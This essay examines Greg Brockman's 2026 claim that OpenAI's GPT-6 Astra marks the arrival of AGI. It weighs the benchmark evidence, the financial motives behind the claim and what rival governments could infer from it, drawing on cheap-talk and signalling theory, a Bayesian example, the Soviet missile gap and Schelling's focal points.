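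Altman and his colleague disagreed less than the quotations suggest. Both thought that OpenAI's models were at or near the level people meant by AGI, and both thought the term vague. But Altman called AGI a marketing term, and his colleague then used it to market a product. Altman himself described Astra as "a significant step forward" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

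At least one Chinese outlet got the sequence wrong. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") reported that Altman made the "marketing term" remark after Brockman's statement, to dampen the excitement, and presented this as an open split between OpenAI's president and its chief executive. Anyone relying on that article would have thought that Altman had taken the claim back.

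### The evidence that Astra was AGI

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, had tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's top score was 99.9%. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them.

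Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software around a model, and it determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one step to the next. The adapted harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write down, and with it Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, mixed the two harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra's score is still about eight times the previous model's, and it is above the 48% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) gives for the average human tester.

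ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve these games with the standard harness, which Astra had not done. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

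Two more companies soon had models with nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists a Google model at 97.46% on 13 October and an Anthropic model at 97.72% on 9 November. If such a score were enough to establish AGI, three companies would have reached it within ten weeks.

The other evidence concerned particular fields. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests without the usual safeguards, Astra broke into hardened web browsers. Its hacking ability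 is weak evidence of general intelligence, since a system could excel at hacking but do poorly in other fields, such as law. A foreign military would still have more reason to care about that ability than about Astra's results on the puzzle games.

OpenAI offered much less evidence on the test its Charter sets. The company has a benchmark for economically valuable work, called GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out. They did include Astra's scores on OpenAI's internal data science tasks (40.9%) and internal design tasks (50%). Without human workers' scores on the same tasks, these scores don't show whether Astra outperforms them.

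OpenAI's own tables also include scores on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61.2, the previous OpenAI model 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Anyone who thinks Astra crossed the AGI threshold has to explain why its predecessor, 0.3 points lower, had not, and why Anthropic's model, 4.5 points higher, had not crossed it first. The index may give too little weight to computer use, where Astra was strongest, but then the arrival of AGI depends on how much one values a single skill.

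The Next Web, citing Forlini's later reporting, says that five figures in OpenAI's announcement changed after the launch. One was Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The changes are too small to affect the argument about AGI, but they show that outsiders were relying on numbers that the company selling Astra could edit.

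### What the specialists objected to

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such things probably exist, but his objection works only against a definition that requires AI to match people at everything. The Charter's definition covers most economically valuable work, so a system could meet it while failing at things that children find easy and nobody pays for.

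Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who works on how to evaluate AI, objected to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and "generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to call Brockman's claim unproven but a weaker reason to call it false, since a confident denial would also need a stable definition.

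TMTPost cites two better-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. LeCun has long maintained that language models cannot lead to AGI and that AGI will require systems that model the physical world, so for him no score on Astra's list could have settled the matter. Ng, who regards AGI as a hype term, has proposed testing whether an AI can do any intellectual task that someone might hire a person to do. This is stricter than the Charter's definition, and nothing OpenAI announced comes close to meeting it.

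### The planned share sale

When Brockman spoke, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Kagi News, citing Reuters, describes a potential flotation at $850 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, puts the company's existing valuation at $852 billion. If being known as the first company to build AGI raised OpenAI's valuation by even 1%, its shareholders would gain about $8.5 billion.

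OpenAI was also trailing its rival Anthropic. According to TMTPost, OpenAI's most recent private valuation was below Anthropic's $965 billion, and Anthropic had higher revenue and had taken the lead in coding tools. TMTPost sees the claim as a way to raise money, because AI companies need capital to buy computing power and investors favor whichever company seems closest to AGI. Walsh similarly said that AGI was not meaningless to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. Writing for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar made a more conventional pitch for Astra, stressing that new capabilities can reach customers directly through products they already use.

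Investors' reaction to Brockman's claim is hard to measure because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares on 3 September. TMTPost's main forecast was that the market would treat a later, internal AGI announcement as one step in a gradual transition, and that valuations would not change. Siegler thought that using the term "AGI" had no commercial downside for OpenAI, but feared that it would add to the public backlash against AI.

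Given the financial motive, we would expect to hear the claim around this time whether or not it was true, so we can learn much less from hearing it.

### Earlier claims, denials and retreats

For 20 months, Altman had alternately come close to the same claim and backed away from it. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Posts by OpenAI staff then set off rumours that the company had already built it. Within weeks Altman denied them, writing that OpenAI was not about to release AGI, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). A company about to release a good but imperfect product has reason to lower expectations as well as to raise them.

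By August 2025, Altman had come to doubt the term "AGI," telling CNBC, "I think it's not a super useful term," according to Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, described a general retreat from the term that summer. Dropping it can also serve a company's interests. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it a way for OpenAI to "steer clear of regulation" while it kept building more powerful models, in a remark quoted by the newsletter enlightenedspectator. Altman's timing was also odd, because OpenAI was still in a dispute with Microsoft over declaring AGI.

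After the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, the claims resumed. Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that real AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Both quotations appear in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Brockman also used the word "spiritual" seven months later.

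The Forbes article also quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI." The quotation appears in *Latest Analysis*, an online summary of the piece. Each man's statement suited his company, because under the contract then in force, OpenAI stood to gain from a verified declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Elon Musk also stood to gain when he argued in 2024 that GPT-4 was AGI, since the claim supported his lawsuit.

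Later that month, Altman said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). By July he had gone further, saying on another podcast, "We are now in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026). The singularity usually means the point at which AI starts to improve so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

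In late August 2026, Altman told TIME magazine that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). TMTPost adds that he thought OpenAI was not quite there yet, and that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, estimated it was 80% of the way. TMTPost objects that nobody outside OpenAI can say what the 80% is a percentage of. Promising an internal system is also convenient for OpenAI, because no customer, regulator or competitor could check whether it had one.

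This forecast is hard to reconcile with what Brockman said less than two weeks later. Astra already existed in August, and OpenAI's chief scientist described what it could do in the same round of interviews. So Altman knew about Astra when he said the company had not quite reached AGI, and Brockman was judging the same model when he said the company had. Since no discovery came in between, they were either using different standards or using the term loosely, and neither published a standard that would show which.

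Outside OpenAI, the most enthusiastic support came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the Monday after the launch, he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age. TMTPost reported that not long before, he had told investors on an earnings call that AGI already existed for many tasks, and had then called the milestone meaningless. The first claim is close to a contradiction, since AGI is supposed to be general. Huang has a commercial interest, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors of the kind Nvidia sells, and every company that wants to catch up will need many too.

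Some academics have made the claim as well. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that human-level AI already existed. They asked whether AI systems had the breadth and depth of ability for which we credit people with general intelligence, and did not require perfection or mastery of every field. Their article deserves more weight than a remark at a product launch because it sets out a standard and an argument that others can dispute. It also makes Brockman's date look arbitrary, since if Chen and colleagues are right, AGI existed at least seven months before he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

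### How often leaders make such claims, and what the claims cost them

Between February and early September 2026, people at OpenAI said publicly at least seven times that AGI, or something beyond it, had arrived or was close. Five of those statements came in the six weeks up to and including the Astra launch. A foreign ministry that treated each statement as a warning would have received one almost every week in August.

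Nearly all of the statements were hedged. Altman said his company had "basically" built AGI, "or very close to it". Brockman, speaking for himself, called the idea "not unreasonable" and left readers to judge. Huang limited one of his claims to many tasks. The boldest claims tended to be revised soonest. Within days, for example, Altman recast his Forbes claim as a spiritual one. Brockman does not seem to have withdrawn his more tentative statement.

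The speakers faced few consequences for these claims beyond some mockery. The Verge's writer greeted Brockman's 80% with "lol and also lmao". None of the speakers appears to have lost a job, a contract or a lawsuit over a claim about AGI. That could change when a company sells shares, because investors can sue over misleading statements in its prospectus, the document it publishes before the sale. A plain statement in a prospectus that OpenAI has built AGI would carry a legal risk that a personal opinion such as "for me personally, I do think we're there" mostly avoids.

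A different statement that OpenAI made about Astra that week did cost it revenue. OpenAI concluded that, under its own written criteria, the model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it delayed the release for more safety testing. It then launched a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. This meant turning away work that some customers would have paid for.

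## How much a declaration tells a rival government

A foreign government cannot inspect OpenAI's systems, so it has to judge a claim like Brockman's partly by how much the company would have lost by making a false one. Economists and political scientists have developed a good deal of theory about such judgments.

### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a firm that has one demanding job and one easy one and doesn't know how able she is. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding job would overwhelm a less able one, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can rely on her answer. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody checks her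 work closely, Sally will claim to be able even if she isn't, and the firm learns nothing by asking. An AI company seeking investors is closer to the second case, because it would like them to believe it has AGI whether or not it does.

Many cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker who wants to exaggerate by a limited amount can still be believed, but only if the message is vague. Suppose an AI system's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company wants listeners to think it is 10 points stronger than it is. If the company gave a number, listeners would subtract 10, so it would add another 10, and the number would soon mean nothing. Two vague words can work better. Suppose listeners take "ordinary" to mean 0 to 30 and assume about 15, and take "AGI" to mean 30 to 100 and assume about 65. A company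 whose system is at 20 wants listeners to think 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "ordinary". A company at 40 wants them to think 50, which is closer to 65, so it says "AGI".

In this example the word "AGI" is truthful, but listeners learn little from it. A military planner who worries only about systems above 95 would raise the estimated chance of one from 5% before the announcement to about 7% afterwards. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, listeners would learn nothing even from the two vague words.

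If whatever helps the speaker hurts the listener equally, the listener can gain nothing from cheap talk, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. The interests of an American company and the Chinese government are not completely opposed, since both would lose from a war. Even so, analysts in Beijing should start from the ordinary meaning of the company's words and then ask why it would want them to believe the claim, as Farrell and Rabin think sensible listeners do anyway.

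### What makes a signal costly

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) explains how people can make a claim credible when nobody would take their word for it. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive they will be. In a version of the model in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, education costs one group less than another. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $100,000, and getting it costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort but a weaker student $150,000. Only the able student gains by getting the degree, so employers can use it to identify able people even if the course taught them nothing. An expensive signal is credible only if sending it would leave a bluffer worse off.

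James Fearon applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished between sinking costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, and tying hands, for example by making a threat so publicly that voters would punish a leader who backed down. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do and called this a puzzle.

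Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested how people react to such signals. Most kinds were more credible than a free signal only when their cost was high. But when the sender had already paid the cost and could recover it by carrying out the threat or promise, even a low cost made the signal more credible.

Fearon and Quek wrote about whether governments mean what they say, but a similar test applies to a company's claim about what it has built. The test is whether the company would have done the same thing without the system. A $50 billion data centre fails, because a company that only hopes to build AGI needs one just as much. A promise to refund every customer if an outside test found that the system could not do the advertised work would pass more easily, because it would cost little if the claim were true and a great deal if it were false. Brockman's remark at the Astra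 launch included no such promise. Even a costly signal can show only that executives believe their claim, because a sincere company that had misjudged its system would send the same one.

### Several audiences for one statement

A company that declares AGI in public speaks to investors, customers, staff and governments at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that an extra audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. For example, a firm wants lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe what it said in private, but both may believe a public statement, because the firm is tempted to lie to them in opposite directions. But heads of state who would be frank with each other in private may just posture when the public is listening.

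A claim to have AGI attracts scrutiny from regulators as well as money from investors. That scrutiny makes the claim informative only if a false claim would cost the company more than it brought in and a true one would not. Suppose investors' belief is worth $10 billion to the company and the extra regulation costs it $4 billion. If both figures are the same whether or not the company has AGI, it gains $6 billion by declaring AGI either way, so nobody learns from the declaration whether it has AGI.

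The consequences of a false declaration would depend on who finds out and what they can do about it. Customers can try a released product and stop paying if it disappoints them, but they are judging its usefulness, and a product can be worth its price without being AGI. Staff are harder to fool. A company that declared AGI when its engineers knew the system was mediocre would risk leaks and resignations, though engineers who own shares have a reason to keep quiet. The company's own government could summon executives and ask for evidence. Repeated false declarations should also make everyone less inclined to believe the next one.

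Investor lawsuits are probably the most serious threat to a company that declares AGI, and the risk depends on the wording. Duke University's *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, contrasts the reports that listed American companies file about major events, which outsiders can often verify, with managers' earnings forecasts, which have some legal protection known as a safe harbour. "We expect AGI by December" is therefore safer to say than "we have AGI". The US safe harbour does not cover statements in connection with a company's first public sale of shares. Even without that protection, an investor who sued over "we have AGI" would have to show that the claim was false, and the company's lawyers would question which definition of AGI the investor was using.

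*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable statements as the two ends of a scale. An audited figure for last year's revenue is near the verifiable end, a remark like Brockman's is near the cheap-talk end, and a claim in a prospectus would be somewhere in the middle.

When a company declares AGI, foreign governments are the audience it has least reason to consider. Researchers at CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, warn that AI companies' incentives may differ from those of their home states. An executive trying to impress investors may not think about how the Chinese government will interpret the same words.

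### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a company in a rival country has a strategically decisive AI system, one that could give that country a lasting military advantage. The company then declares AGI. The government thinks there was an 80% chance the company would do this if it had such a system and a 40% chance if it did not, because companies like to boast. In 2,000 such cases, the company would have the system in 100 and declare AGI in 80 of those. It would lack the system in the other 1,900 but still declare AGI in 760 of them. The company would therefore have the system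 in 80 of the 840 cases with a declaration, so the declaration should raise the government's estimate from 5% to about 9.5%.

The table gives this result and three variations. Each starts again from 5%.

| What the government learns | Probability with a decisive system | Probability without one | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company declares AGI | 0.8 | 0.4 | about 9.5% |
| A company declares AGI, but the owner of a decisive system would usually hide it | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 2.6% |
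| A panel that tests for strategic abilities confirms the declaration | 0.7 | 0.05 | about 42% |
| A panel that tests only commercial value confirms the declaration | 0.7 | 0.5 | about 7% |

In the second row, the declaration is reassuring. A company with a decisive system might keep it secret to protect its lead or because its government ordered it to, so a company that announces its system publicly probably has a less dangerous one.

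Even if the two panels are equally expert and honest, the commercial panel barely changes the government's belief, because many systems that are useless for winning a war would also pass its test. Verification therefore informs a rival only if it tests for the capabilities that the rival fears. If the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 had used the Charter's definition of AGI, its verdict would have been closer to the fourth row than to the third.

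An analyst could go badly wrong by counting related statements as independent evidence. The seven statements about AGI from people at OpenAI in 2026 came from colleagues with the same information and the same reasons to speak, so the seventh should have added almost nothing to the first. Treating all seven as independent, each with the strength in the first row, would raise the government's belief in the example from 5% to about 87%.

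The starting belief matters just as much. A government that already put the chance at 30% would raise it to about 46% after hearing the plain declaration in the first row. Two governments could therefore agree about how much companies boast, yet one might file the news away while the other calls an emergency meeting.

### Better evidence than a declaration

An intelligence service would look for evidence that a company could not easily fake or would not produce just to impress investors. The simplest test is to buy access to a released model and try it on problems that matter for security, such as finding flaws in military software. This avoids the argument over definitions, but it tends to understate what the company has, because the public version may refuse dangerous tasks, as Astra's did, and the company may have a better model in private. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju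 and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains that models can now spend longer reasoning before they answer, and that many tasks a model fails on low effort become possible with enough computing power. A tester with a small budget could therefore miss an ability that a state with a large data centre could use.

Computing capacity helps show how widely a country could use a system once it had one. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that governments could track energy use and the scale of training as well as published test results. An analyst might learn more from a change in how a company uses its processors than from the total number. If the company cut off paying customers to run a new model for itself, it would be giving up income, which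 is hard to explain unless it valued the model's work more highly. It might also be training the next model, so an analyst would want to know how long this went on.

Stolen research would tell a rival government even more. Miles Brundage writes in the same collection that the leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers. Stealing a model might not settle whether it was AGI, but the government could test it on its own military problems. Internal test results would also be useful, because employees write them for colleagues and have less reason to exaggerate.

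People are another source of information for a rival government. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that human spies still matter, and reports that the CIA was already worrying about Soviet work on "artificial-intelligence" in 1964. An intelligence service might notice that a laboratory's best researchers had moved to a government site, stopped attending conferences or turned down much better-paid jobs. Each of these has innocent explanations, but several at once from the same small team would be harder to dismiss.

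Sudden secrecy has alarmed a government's scientists before. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for articles on nuclear fission and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded correctly, without any American announcement, that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

With the figures in the second row of the table, ordinary silence would raise the government's belief only from 5% to about 6.6%, since most companies without a decisive system say nothing either. Belief would rise to about 34% if a company that had always published its results abruptly stopped without explanation, assuming this is ten times as likely with a decisive system as without one. The factor of ten is a guess, and it may well be too high for AI companies, because they often withhold research just to keep it from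 competitors. Secrecy would be a stronger sign than an announcement mainly when it hurt the company's business, for example by delaying a product or forcing it to cancel a share sale.

### Khrushchev's missile boasts, 1957–1961

The United States took Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles seriously, although this reasoning implies that a rival should mostly ignore boasts that require no sacrifice. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. The test was real, and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. Soviet leaders then described a missile force they did not have. In February 1959 Khrushchev said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June, CIA analysts examined such statements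 and accepted as fact that mass production had begun, according to an account in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and documents.

In an estimate approved in February 1960, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The Air Force expected 640 by mid-1963. The Soviet Union actually had 4 launchers in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963. The error mattered because the United States relied heavily on bombers to retaliate. According to a later *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, the largest of three projected Soviet programmes could have severely damaged most US bomber bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961.

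Americans had their own reasons to believe in this "missile gap". The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a bigger Soviet threat, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Opposition politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, used the gap against President Eisenhower. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Kennedy relied on official figures that the agencies later reduced. The boasts persuaded Washington with the help of a genuine missile test, strict Soviet secrecy and an audience in which many people would benefit if the claims were true.

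By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm a single operational missile outside the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed hundreds of thousands of construction workers, whose activity should have been visible. The Air Force answered that American spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. That was true, so the failure to find missiles could not settle the argument.

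The United States had meanwhile responded as if the threat were real. After the Soviet successes of 1957, it started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack and funded new scientific studies and student aid. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and soon had far more than the Soviet Union. According to Bird and Bird, the gap favoured America by 1961 at the latest, and probably by 1959. The 1957 test and Sputnik would have caused much of this build-up even without Khrushchev's speeches, so it is hard to say how many American missiles were due to the speeches.

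Satellites largely settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. As later flights covered more of the country, many suspected missile sites turned out not to be missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which the State Department later published, lowered the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 and noted that propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50, but even the lowered estimate was more than twice the true number.

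Khrushchev wanted Washington to believe his bluff about Soviet strategic weapons, not least while he was demanding concessions over Berlin. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) studies how Soviet leaders tried to exploit these weapons politically, and how far their threats differed from their capabilities. A company that declares AGI usually has investors and customers in mind and gains nothing by frightening a foreign army. Its claim can be false without any strategic plan behind it, so a foreign government has less reason to look for one.

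Khrushchev also commanded the missiles he talked about. A company's president can't order an attack, and a powerful AI system becomes military power only if the armed forces adopt it or the government takes it over. The Soviet claim was easier to settle, too, because whether a launcher exists is a clear question and a satellite can photograph one, while no photograph can show whether a model is AGI. But anyone can pay to test much of what an AI company makes, which was not possible with Soviet missiles.

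The Soviet Union faced the American missiles that its boasting had encouraged, which gave Khrushchev at least some reason for restraint. An AI executive who exaggerates may raise the company's share price, while any foreign hostility falls mostly on the country. The company's government is better placed to limit the damage by telling rival governments what it knows about the system. Those governments may not believe it either, but it would have more to lose than the company if they caught it lying.

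## Whether a declaration could become a marker that states coordinate on

A government may have to respond to a declaration even if it learns almost nothing from it, because other governments might respond. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how this can happen in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which studies how people and states settle on the same outcome without a formal agreement.

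### Schelling's focal points

Schelling asked his students when and where they would wait for a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon, under the clock in Grand Central Station. A quiet café might be nicer, but anyone who went there would probably wait alone. The students chose the station because they expected the stranger to choose it and to expect the same of them. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

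The game theory of the time could not easily explain this, because meeting at noon is no better than meeting at 11:17. The economist Janssen describes one later attempt to explain it, which looks at how players use differences in the way their options are described. An option's name can therefore affect whether players choose it, even when it is no better than the others.

Focal points can also work when players want different things. In an example from *anchoring for coordination*, an online essay on Schelling, two players each choose heads or tails without talking. If both choose heads, one gets $1 and the other $3. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Most pairs settle on heads because people usually name it first. The player who prefers tails still chooses heads because $1 is better than nothing.

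Schelling applied the idea to the Second World War, in which neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe. He argued that enemies could keep to a limit of "no gas" without negotiating because it was simple. "Some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and each side would have answered them differently.

### How a claim that nobody believes could still work

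A focal point depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used the idea to explain public ceremonies and some kinds of advertising, such as the 1984 Super Bowl commercial that introduced Apple's Macintosh computer. The machine would be more useful if many other people bought one, and each viewer knew that millions of others were watching. A letter to every household could have carried the same facts, but nobody would have known who else had read it.

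Barry O'Neill, who studies international conflict with game theory, distinguishes in *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999) between symbolic events that inform people of something and those that change what people expect of one another, even though nobody has become stronger or learned anything about the enemy's weapons.

A declaration of AGI could work in the second way. Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to wait or to prepare by buying up chips and putting AI laboratories under guard. If both wait, each gets a benefit of 10. A government that prepares gets 6 whatever the other does, because preparing is expensive. A government that waits while the other prepares gets nothing.

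At first, each government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will prepare. Waiting is then worth 9 on average, so both wait. Then a company declares AGI. Analysts in both capitals think the claim is nonsense, but each government now sees a 50% chance that the other will prepare. Waiting is now worth only 5 on average, so both prepare. Each sees the other preparing and concludes that it was right to worry. In this example, a government prepares once it puts the chance above 40%, regardless of how good the company's system is.

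The weak point is the jump from 10% to 50%. An announcement produces it only if governments already have some reason to expect a reaction from each other. Published crisis exercises such as RAND's might give them one, because they show foreign readers that American planners have rehearsed for a declaration. Experience can also lead states to coordinate on ignoring declarations. If two governments have watched each other ignore six claims, each would naturally expect the other to ignore the seventh.

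### Who would coordinate on what

A declaration would probably work most easily as a coordination marker within a single government. Officials in the defence ministry, the intelligence services and the trade ministry might all want tighter control of AI companies, but none might want to propose it alone and lose. A widely publicised declaration would give them a moment to submit their proposals together. They would not have to believe the declaration, only expect their colleagues to find the moment suitable. Officials who oppose the controls could also see the opportunity coming and prepare for it.

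Allies have a different problem because they can talk to each other, but Schelling thought that focal points also shape open bargaining. Suppose ten allies agree that they should restrict exports of some AI technology at a certain stage but cannot agree on the stage. They might settle on "when a company declares AGI" because it is the one proposal that everyone remembers, even if half the delegations think it is a poor one.

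Rivals might treat a declaration as the moment to open talks, or each might treat it as the moment when the other will start an emergency programme. The claim itself favours neither response, so habit and suspicion would decide. Between the United States and China, both seem more likely to make each side expect an emergency programme from the other. Conflict also weakens focal points in general. Experiments had already shown this when *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2021) tested whether making an option more prominent could compensate. The paper's reasoning was that players whose interests conflict care less about the solution that a focal point offers. A declaration that could help three ministries in Washington coordinate may therefore do little to help Washington coordinate with Beijing.

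### How Brockman's statement measures up

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are the best available test, because no other claim to have reached AGI accompanied such an important product. The remarks were highly visible. Newspapers and technology sites in several countries reported them within days, so no government could assume that another had missed them. The coverage soon dropped Brockman's qualifications, but even this inaccuracy may have helped, because a focal point depends more on what everyone thinks was said than on the actual words.

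The statement did badly on uniqueness. In a passage that Colwell quotes, Schelling calls uniqueness essential because it "avoids ambiguousness". Two people who agree to meet under the station clock may miss each other if the station has seven clocks. A government looking for the start of the AGI era could pick Sam Altman's February 2026 claim, Brockman's September claim or any of several others, and each new claim makes the earlier ones less distinctive.

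Brockman's statement was ambiguous, like "some gas", because he would not say whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. An official who wanted to act on it would first have had to persuade colleagues that it was a declaration.

It is harder to judge whether states would understand a declaration in the same way. Near Future Laboratory's *More on schelling point* (2003) quotes an argument that the same option stands out to two people only if they sort their options in the same way. Asked to match a partner's choice from 2, 9 and 100, a mathematician might pick 2, the only even prime number, while a shopkeeper might pick 100 because it is round. Two mathematicians or two shopkeepers would match, but a mathematician and a shopkeeper would not. American and Chinese officials may likewise interpret a declaration of AGI differently. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can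 also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes many ordinary products, so a Chinese official could hear that an American company had built it and see nothing significant in the announcement.

### What would make a declaration a stronger marker

A formal verdict would fix some of these faults. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 would have given one answer on one date, and its members could not have said a week later that they meant it spiritually. That panel seems to have disappeared with the AGI clause. A panel appointed by several governments would be better still, because each government would know beforehand that the others were waiting for the panel's answer.

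A head of state's endorsement should be more powerful, since foreign governments already study what presidents say to predict what they will do. But President Trump's use of a related term shows how an endorsement can make a marker less clear. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order directing the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and asked Congress to write the term into law. The order's title, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), could suggest that a threshold had been crossed, but the order renamed technology that the government already had.

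*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Just over a week after that period ended, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found several definitions in circulation and some agencies still writing "AI". Under the order, even a chatbot that answers questions about farm subsidies is called super intelligence. If an American president announces that the country has built a real superintelligence, foreign translators will have to work out whether the word means that or ordinary AI.

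This case also shows how a company can try to manufacture a marker. "Welcome to the AGI era" was a launch slogan, and such slogans are meant to make people remember a date. But a company cannot make the Chinese government expect the American government to act on its words, and its investors would gain little if it could.

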